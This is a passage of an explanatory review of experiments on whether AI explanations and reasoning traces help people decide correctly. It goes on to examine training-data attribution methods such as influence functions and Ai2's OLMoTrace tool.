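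| Gain in accuracy from the first phase to the second (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

In every group, participants agreed with the AI less and became more accurate once they had the extra rating. But those who saw reasoning still agreed with the AI more often than those who didn't, and their accuracy improved by two or three points less. One paragraph of reasoning had nearly the same effect on agreement as several.

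"Crowds out" is a strong description of this result. Chen and colleagues report that showing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, so the groups that saw it started from a higher level. This accounts for some of their smaller gain. The difference in gains doesn't by itself show how much less accurate they were at the end.

The reasoning was also more one-sided than a real trace. Chen and colleagues had a language model turn the original trace into a short narrative. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, and for the brief version, they ruled out endings such as "difficult to decide". A real trace can include doubts and abandoned attempts, which might have made people more careful. The experiment is therefore better evidence about tidy summaries, which many products show, than about unedited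 traces.

### Agreement with the verdict

People may also judge an explanation by whether they like its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with moral questions, on which readers often have strong opinions. Each of 800 people saw a picture with a short description, and an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable. The AI gave step-by-step reasoning that was either sound or contained an error the researchers had introduced. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement with the judgement and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

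| Reasoning | Participants reporting an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Left out an important step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Contained an invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust correlated strongly with whether users agreed with the verdict (0.82) and less strongly with whether they reported an error (−0.45). Park and colleagues conclude that users often equate trust with agreement, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. The table doesn't support the claim about flaws, since contradictions and inventions lowered trust by about a point.

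The study also can't separate participants' existing opinions from the effect of the reasoning. They rated their agreement with the verdict only after reading the reasoning, so some may have disagreed because they had found a mistake in it. Asking for their opinions before showing them the AI's would help, as Chen and colleagues did with hiring decisions.

The tone of the AI's reasoning affected how well people checked it, but not how much they trusted the AI. When the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Average trust was 2.70 with both confident and neutral wording, so a survey of trust alone would not have detected the drop in error reporting.

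Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common fault in reasoning from six AI models, and they were also the hardest to notice. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, participants missed it and still reported high agreement or trust, about twice the rate for contradictions or invented details. To notice an omission, readers have to know what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. In the hiring experiment, the AI's reasoning drew some participants towards its recommendation even though the researchers had told them which rating it lacked.

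## Experiments on whether explanations improve joint decisions

Reasons made people accept more of Theta's answers, right and wrong alike. A simple example shows why that can leave their decisions no better.

Suppose the walker has 100 plants to identify, each either cow parsley or hemlock, and an app that names 50 of them correctly. Without explanations, the walker accepts 30 of the 50 right answers and 20 of the 50 wrong ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the walker identifies 30 + 30 = 60 plants correctly. If explanations lead the walker to accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, the total is 40 + 20 = 60, the same as before.

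If the app is right about 80 plants, the same change in behaviour looks like progress. Accepting 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones gives the walker 48 + 12 = 60. Explanations raise both rates by 20 percentage points, as before, and the score becomes 64 + 8 = 72. In general, if explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount *d*, and the app is right in a share *p* of cases, accuracy changes by

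$$p\,d - (1-p)\,d = (2p-1)\,d.$$

The walker has gained 12 points without becoming better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and would have scored 80 by accepting every answer. This would look like a success in an experiment that only compared people with and without explanations.

### More acceptance, same accuracy

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, and in every one the AI would have done better alone. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI and its explanations, while the AI by itself was right 87.0% of the time.

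They therefore designed an experiment in which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online and excluded some with a screening test. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews, while for logic questions it was an argument of at most two sentences, written by a person. Participants earned more for correct answers, and on the reviews they could also earn a bonus, but not by just copying the AI.

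On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not clearly improve the results further. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw words highlighted as an explanation scored 88%. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations for the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

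Book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved accuracy by about 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong, which most people could classify correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

Participants still liked some of the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw highlights chosen by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy.

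### What the meta-analyses found

In the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, they expressed each one as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

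People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Explanations made no significant difference to either figure.

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 142 | 228 |
| Person and AI, compared with the person alone | +0.62 | +0.65 |
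| Person and AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. The table is a reason to doubt that the usual kinds of explanation help, but it doesn't show that no explanation does. It compares groups of experiments that also differ in other ways, and a few explanations could work well even if most don't and the average effect is poor.

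A much better predictor was whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Cabrera and colleagues' experiments on warnings about known failures include an example of each. On birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. On hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to overrule the AI.

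In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analyse the same problem mathematically. Suppose the decision is yes or no, and any answer the person and the AI agree on is final. The pair then beats the AI only if the person corrects the AI's wrong answers more often than they replace its right answers with wrong ones, as in the earlier plant example. The pair beats the person only if the AI's right answers replace the person's wrong ones more often than its wrong answers replace the person's right ones. An explanation that makes the person overrule the AI less often, by the same proportion whether the AI is right or wrong, can bring the pair's accuracy closer to the AI's but never above it. In seven medical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found that a large advantage for the AI could discourage people from correcting it.

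In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with an AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by an effect size of 0.35.

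This time, working with the AI improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. That is more encouraging than the earlier result, but the same pattern would appear if explanations made people accept a strong AI's answers more often, as with the walker. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link between explanations and whether the person and AI together did better than the better of the two alone. They also tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

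### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Explanations that make mistakes easy to find can help more than these averages suggest. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they expect to gain. If checking the explanation takes as much work as the task itself, people have little reason to check.

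A simplified calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let *T* be the effort of doing the task, *V* the effort of checking the explanation, and *L* the cost of a mistake, all in minutes. The AI is right in a share *p* of cases. Suppose a check always exposes a mistake, and the person then does the task correctly. Doing everything alone costs *T*, accepting everything costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and checking costs *V* + (1 − *p*)*T*. Checking is the cheapest option when

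$$V < pT \quad\text{and}\quad V < (1-p)(L-T).$$

An explanation is worth checking only if the check, plus redoing the task when the AI is wrong, takes less time on average than doing the task unaided. That time must also be less than the harm from the mistakes it prevents, measured in time. The more often the AI is right, the quicker the check has to be. If a task takes 10 minutes and a mistake is as bad as losing 30 minutes, checking an AI that is right 80% of the time is worthwhile if it takes less than 4 minutes. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the limit falls to 24 seconds.

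Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument with 731 people in five studies. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn as a line through the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the line had no clear effect on overreliance. On 50 by 50 mazes, which take much longer to solve, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers. They also chose the right exit more often, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

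The researchers then gave other participants the same route in words ("left, up, right" and so on). Although the route had helped in its earlier form, people who read these directions accepted about as many wrong answers as people with no explanation, presumably because following a long list of turns through a maze is tedious.

People also checked more carefully when they had more to gain. Among 114 participants, overreliance fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests that people overrely partly because they choose to put in less effort, so experiments with low pay may exaggerate overreliance.

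In another version, the line turned blue after it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an answer they can see is wrong, but the design has little practical use, because software that can detect the illegal move could reject the answer itself.

The last study measured how much money explanations were worth to people. People valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to read. In this study, the explanations people wanted also helped them.

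### How far the account extends

Mazes are unusual because a valid route proves that the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that, for AI advice in general, explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either alone only if the person can use them to verify the answer. Of the 29 combinations of study and task they list, they judged that the explanation allowed people to check the answer in five, and in all five the pair did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so without explanations.

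Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a user check the AI's answer. A user can verify where somebody was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but can't tell from highlighted praise in a film review whether the reviewer liked the film, because the complaints may come later.

An explanation may also support one answer without showing that it is better than the alternatives. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a line to one exit doesn't help much, but lines to all three would. Fok and Weld predicted this but did not test it.

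On this account, an explanation for a single decision doesn't need to be faithful to the model. A valid route leads out of the maze however the AI found it. Even a poor AI can be useful if people can check its answers easily. For example, a person might be right 80% of the time alone, and an AI only 10% of the time. If the explanations let the person recognise every right answer the AI gives, and the person solves the other cases alone, their expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

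The perfect record of the five successful cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, and they acknowledge that ease of checking is a matter of degree. For example, they classified written explanations of trivia answers as allowing checking, but not written explanations of LSAT answers.

A later experiment challenges the LSAT classification. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, along with an AI's answers, six of which were correct.

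| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Replaced wrong answers with the right one | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so the explanations did more than persuade them. The expert explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, were only a sentence or two long. ChatGPT-5 may have set out more of the argument, giving readers more to check. But each group had only 20 people, and even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The pair beat the AI's 60%, but because everyone had the AI's help, the experiment doesn't show whether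 the pair beat people working alone.

The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing part of a pattern. In one study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation. In a separate study with 100 people, explanations again brought no clear improvement over the answer alone. People can check an explanation of a logic question against the text of the argument, but for a visual puzzle they have to find the described pattern in the picture, which may be nearly as hard as solving the puzzle.

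An explanation also has to contain something the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments from this point of view. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a review was positive or negative, and the explanations highlighted words they had just read, so they learned little that was useful and new.

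### The false-trust experiment

People often use chatbots for tasks they couldn't do themselves, and they can't easily check the answers. Few experiments measure whether a language model's explanations lead to correct decisions, as *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) points out. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati ran such an experiment with problems that most participants could not solve (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026).

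They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct, without having to solve the problem themselves, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

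Five groups of 25 people saw DeepSeek-R1's answer. One group saw only the answer, while the other four also saw, respectively, the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments after seeing the answer, so they didn't record how DeepSeek-R1 had reached it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Correct judgements |
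|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and say that only the arguments for and against reduced it below the level without explanations. Their own figures contradict this, because false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

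The conflict arises because false trust can fall while people accept more wrong answers. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, if people accept a share *r* of the right ones and *w* of the wrong ones, false trust is

$$\frac{w}{w+r}.$$

Out of 100 answers, people who saw no explanation accepted about 30 right ones and 27 wrong ones. Those who read an argument for the answer accepted 37 right ones and 29 wrong ones. The two extra mistakes fit the paper's warning, but with seven more right answers accepted as well, mistakes made up a smaller share of the total accepted.

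The warning doesn't apply to the reasoning traces, even if we count only the wrong answers people accepted. People who saw a trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, and people who saw a summary accepted slightly fewer of them. The traces also led people to accept many more right answers.

In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust in the group without explanations to the participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the other groups came from the same population. If people with limited knowledge make better judgements after reading an explanation, the explanation helped them.

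However, the experiment is too small to establish that benefit. Each group made about 200 judgements. Even if all of them were independent, the difference between 53.8% and 60.4% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The one-point difference in false trust between full traces and two-sided arguments is much too small to show which is better. Some figures also differ by about a point between the paper's tables.

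People were equally accurate with traces and two-sided arguments, partly because the AI was wrong half the time. They judged right answers more accurately with traces and wrong answers more accurately with two-sided arguments. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would judge about 69% of answers correctly with traces and 65% with two-sided arguments. If the AI were usually wrong, they would judge more answers correctly with two-sided arguments.

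Fok and Weld raise a related objection to judging people by whether each answer they accept is right. Someone who knows that an AI is far more accurate than they are chooses sensibly by following it, even when it turns out to be wrong.

Explanations seemed most useful on problems that participants said they couldn't solve. On these, participants judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation, 58.9% with a trace and 56.7% with two-sided arguments. On problems where participants said they knew the answer immediately, those without explanations did best, at 80.0%. There were few such cases, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who already knows the answer can check the AI's answer without an explanation.

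Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace, even though only the trace came from the model that gave the answer. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. People may have called a trace helpful because it had convinced them, so these figures don't show that a helpful trace makes people less accurate.

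### Arguments for and against an answer

Presenting both sides is reasonable, though this experiment doesn't prove that it works. Someone who reads only an argument for an answer has to think of the objections without help, which is difficult in an unfamiliar subject.

The quality of the objections matters, though, and a model that has to argue against a correct answer may not produce good ones. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer mostly listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without showing that the AI had made any of them. A careful reader might take such weak objections as a sign that the answer was right, but a reader who couldn't follow the mathematics might just become less sure.

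People who doubt an AI's answer usually need to find a better one, as they do when the AI gives a low confidence score, but Palod and colleagues' participants did not have to. Bansal and colleagues had earlier tested a similar idea by highlighting evidence for both possible verdicts on a review, in some versions only when the AI was unsure. People who saw evidence for both verdicts in those uncertain cases followed the AI less often, but their final decisions were not clearly more accurate.

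### Clearer presentation

Reasoning traces might help more if they were easier to read. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) report in *RETRACE* that one small model produces more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on an average mathematics question. They built a tool that uses another language model to divide a trace into labelled stages and summarise each one. The tool displays the stages as nested boxes or along a timeline, and users can open any stage to read the original text.

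In a study with 18 people, including some from outside computing, both displays helped participants understand the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort than the raw text did. The reduced effort matters because people in earlier studies skimmed or ignored explanations that took too long to read. The maze experiments also showed that changing only how an explanation is presented can reduce overreliance.

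But the drawn route helped in the mazes because anyone could see when it passed through a wall. Felder and colleagues measured understanding, effort and confidence in judging the reasoning, not whether people accepted fewer wrong answers. A timeline can show that the model chose a formula in its second stage and checked the arithmetic in its fourth. If the formula is wrong, a reader who doesn't know the right one will understand the reasoning better but still miss the mistake. The summaries may also leave out the step containing the error.

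Researchers could test whether clearer traces improve decisions by repeating Palod and colleagues' experiment with Felder and colleagues' displays. They would need larger groups and an AI about as accurate as the products people use. They should also ask participants who reject the AI's answer to give their own.

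## How outputs are traced to training data, and what a trace shows

If the plant app identifies a hemlock as cow parsley, it may be because some of its training photos were mislabelled. A heatmap of the walker's photo wouldn't show that, but training-data attribution might, since it looks for the training examples behind an output. People often call the result a trace, but it is unrelated to a reasoning trace.

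### Removing one example at a time

The standard definition describes an experiment. Train the model, then train it again without one of its examples, and compare how wrong the two versions are on the same test case. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, define the score of a training example *z* as

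$$s(z) = L_{-z} - L.$$

*L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on the test case, and $L_{-z}$ is the loss after retraining without *z*. A positive score means the example helped, because the model does worse without it. A negative score means the example made the model worse.

A very small model can show how this works. It learns from the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12 and always predicts their mean, 6. The true value is 4, so the squared-error loss is (6 − 4)² = 4.

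| Number removed | New prediction | New loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.33 | 11.1 | +7.1 |
| 4 | 6.67 | 7.1 | +3.1 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The 12 made the prediction worse, since the prediction would have been exactly right without it. The 2 helped most, because the prediction is too high and the 2 pulls it down more than the 4 does. A tool that looked for the training example closest to the true value would pick the 4, which equals the true value but has less than half the influence of the 2.

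The scores also depend on what we want to explain. The scores in the table show what made the prediction more or less accurate. To find out why the model answered 6, whether or not 6 is right, we can measure the loss against 6 instead of 4. The 12 then has the highest score (+4), because removing it changes the prediction most.

End users are usually in this second position, since they don't know the true answer. For a language model, researchers can measure the loss on the answer itself, which is lower when the model assigns it a higher probability. The highest-scoring examples are then the ones that made the answer more probable, but the answer may still be false.

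### Estimating the effect without retraining

Scoring every example exactly would take one extra training run per example. One of the open language models discussed below was trained on 3.2 billion documents, so scoring them all would take 3.2 billion extra runs.

Influence functions avoid this by estimating the effect from the finished model. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain, the method works out how the model's settings would shift if an example counted slightly less in training, and how that shift would change the loss on the test case. For a test case *z′* and *n* training examples, the estimate is

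$$s(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how quickly the loss on the training example changes as each of the model's settings changes, so it describes the direction and strength of the example's pull on the settings. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the settings move. Its inverse converts the pull into a movement. A weak pull can move the settings a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but they barely move where it curves steeply, because the other examples hold them in place. The gradient $\nabla L(z')$ then converts the movement into a change in the loss on the test case. The factor 1/*n* is each example's share of the average loss.

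In the small example, the gradient for a training number *z* is 2(6 − *z*), the curvature is 2 and the gradient for the test case is 2(6 − 4) = 4. The estimate is therefore

$$\frac{1}{4} \cdot 4 \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot 2(6 - z) = 6 - z.$$

That gives +4 for the 2, +2 for the 4, 0 for the 6 and −6 for the 12. The order from most helpful to most harmful is correct, but the sizes are wrong, and the 12 now seems to matter more than the 2. The formula treats removing an example as a tiny change, but removing one of four numbers is not tiny. With thousands of numbers, the estimates for such a simple model would be very close.

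For a language model, *H* is far too big to calculate. It would have 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Researchers therefore use approximations, the crudest of which ignores the curvature and compares only the two gradients.

Another shortcut works because the formula gives the same result if *z* and *z′* swap places. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, train the model a little further on the test case, then check which training examples' losses have changed. This takes less computation because the computationally heavy step, adjusting the model, involves one test case instead of every training example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to generated text. It adjusts one copy of the model towards the text and another away from it, then ranks the training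 examples by how much their loss changes.

### Why scores for single examples are unstable

The formula assumes that training has brought the model to a point where any change to the settings would raise the average loss. Deep networks rarely meet this assumption. Their loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. Researchers can adjust *H* so that the calculation still works, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that the result then no longer estimates the effect of retraining without the example.

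*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested influence estimates on image classifiers. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. They also depended on technical choices and on which test cases the researchers picked. Because the reason for this fragility was still unclear, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) revisited these experiments and examined the procedures researchers use to validate the estimates.

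Even exact retraining gives unstable results, so a better formula would not solve the whole problem. Training usually involves chance, such as in the order of the training examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Ko and colleagues note that this random variation is often much larger than the effect of one example. The example that ranks highest after one run may therefore rank much lower after the next.

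Repetition in the data is a separate problem. If a thousand web pages mention the purple blotches on hemlock stems, removing one still leaves 999. Each page may therefore score close to zero, even if the model learned about the blotches only from these pages.

Riedl and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, studied Olmo 3, a family of language models whose maker, the research institute Ai2, publishes the training data. They wanted to find which parts of that data support social reasoning, which Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes as interpreting people's beliefs, emotions and intentions. Scores for single documents were too noisy, so they reduced the noise by adding up the scores within each of 576 combinations of topic and format. Literature was among the topics that scored highly for a test of social reasoning. When the researchers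 made the model unlearn high-scoring topics, its results on the matching test fell more than when it unlearned randomly chosen material.

A result like this can show users what kind of text a skill depends on, but not which documents influenced the answer they received.

### Tests on language models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested an assumption often made in studies of attribution in language models, that a document with a high score must be relevant. They trained small GPT-2-style models twice, once on a full collection of text and once without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They then kept the test questions that only the model trained on the full collection got right. The removed sentences had presumably helped that model answer those questions correctly, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

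Success varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the same pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30%. For facts, such as a country's capital, it was at most 35% for a model trained on a mixed collection of texts and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. An ordinary keyword search did worse on facts and on two of the four grammatical patterns, but it found the reflexives every time.

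The other highly ranked sentences were rarely random. "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, though, the connection was often weak. In the Wikipedia model's top ten, 66% of sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects (Paris but not France, say), and only 19% named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute part of this to their score correction, which gives extra weight to names in very short sentences.

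These fragments may have had a real effect. By the paper's figures, the Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its training data covered well. After the researchers removed the sentences that named both halves of each fact, and many that named only one, the retrained model lost 261 of those facts and kept the other 400 or so. The filter may have missed some sentences, but a model can also piece a fact together from scattered mentions, in which case no single document is the source.

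The tests also relied on information a user wouldn't have, namely which answer was right. For the figures above, the researchers compared each sentence's influence on the right answer with its influence on a wrong one. For facts, ranking sentences by their influence on the right answer alone gave similar results, but for reflexives the comparison was essential.

The difficulty remains with larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and others of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. A user checking one answer won't search through 500 documents, though a developer looking for a fault might.

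*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimates of how much training examples influenced a language model corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed those examples or changed their weight. Different methods can also point to different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. A company might do this to deny using a writer's work, and a user who sees only the final list of examples couldn't tell.

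### How OLMoTrace finds matches

In April 2025, Ai2 released a tool that looks for passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It does not estimate influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool searches the 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) that make up the complete training data of Ai2's model OLMo 2.

The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur somewhere in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or start in the middle of a word. Comparing every stretch with every document would take far too long, so Ai2 prepared an index in advance. It lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find the longest match for the text starting at a given point in the answer, the software looks up where that text would fall in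 the list. The longest match is always at the start of the text at one of the two neighbouring entries.

Most of these stretches are everyday phrases, so the tool keeps only the most unusual. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, so long stretches with rare words score lowest. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, or about 23 stretches for an answer of average length.

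For each remaining stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping stretches and extracts from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the user's question and the whole answer. Users see the matching passages highlighted in the answer and the documents in a panel beside it. The strongest colours mark the most relevant ones.

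In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. This is fast enough to use in a chat, and no influence function can run fast enough for that on data of this size.

### How relevant the matches are

Liu and colleagues had a language model rate the documents for these 98 conversations from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match for what the user wanted to know). The top-ranked document averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. A human expert had given similar ratings to an earlier version (1.90 and 1.43). About 63% of the top-ranked documents scored 2 or 3, so more than a third were too general or about something else. The ratings measure only whether a document is on the right topic, so one that contradicts the answer could still score 3.

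The paper warns users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. But it also suggests using the tool for fact checking, and Ai2 advertised this use at the launch. In the paper's example, a model's answer includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The user finds the same words in a training document, follows the link to the original web page and judges whether the page is reliable. This can work, but only because the user reads and assesses the page. The match itself shows that somebody wrote the same words before, but they may be false.

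The warning about causes is also justified. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,000 passages that a model had memorised, meaning it could continue them word for word from their opening. The researchers removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model, which could still complete a significant share of the passages. So even when OLMoTrace finds an exact copy of a sentence, the model might have written the same sentence without that copy in its training data.

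Exact matches can also miss the most important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on answers to moral questions. Little of the text matched the training data, and the matches were mostly in the reasoning around the judgement, not in the judgement.

In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. The model wrongly described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. OLMoTrace found stock phrases, such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a page about someone else. None of the documents looked relevant to him. The phrase matches don't explain why the model invented two jobs, although Ai2 had promised "full traceability back to training data" in its announcement, *Olmo 3*, and said in a passage Willison quotes that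 users can see why the model does what it does.

The lack of a match for the false claims wasn't a useful warning either, because a true statement in new words also has no match, and a popular myth may have thousands.

### Small changes that hide the original

OLMoTrace reliably finds exact copies. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), a version researchers rebuilt from Liu and colleagues' description found the original document for all 192 passages copied from training data. It does much worse when the wording has changed slightly.

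Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested this with computer code, which models often adapt by changing names. They compared OLMoTrace with their own tool, which first looks for code with a similar structure and then compares the details. They cut fragments out of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some of the repeated names with random ones, and measured how high each tool ranked the original. A tool scores 100% if it always ranks the original first and 50% if it always ranks it second.

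| Length of fragment (tokens) | OLMoTrace | Gurioli and colleagues' tool |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 | 67.3% | 99.3% |

OLMoTrace did better only on the shortest fragments, which rarely contain a changed name. In longer fragments, changed names break the match into short pieces that many other programs also contain.

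The comparison may be slightly unfair, because the paper describes OLMoTrace's fragments as altered, while only half of the fragments used to score the other tool were. But this difference can't explain a gap of 45 points, since the other tool's average score fell by only four points when the researchers replaced names far more often. A more important limitation is that people wrote the test code, not a model. The test therefore shows how well the tools find a known original, but not whether a model's output came from the code they find.

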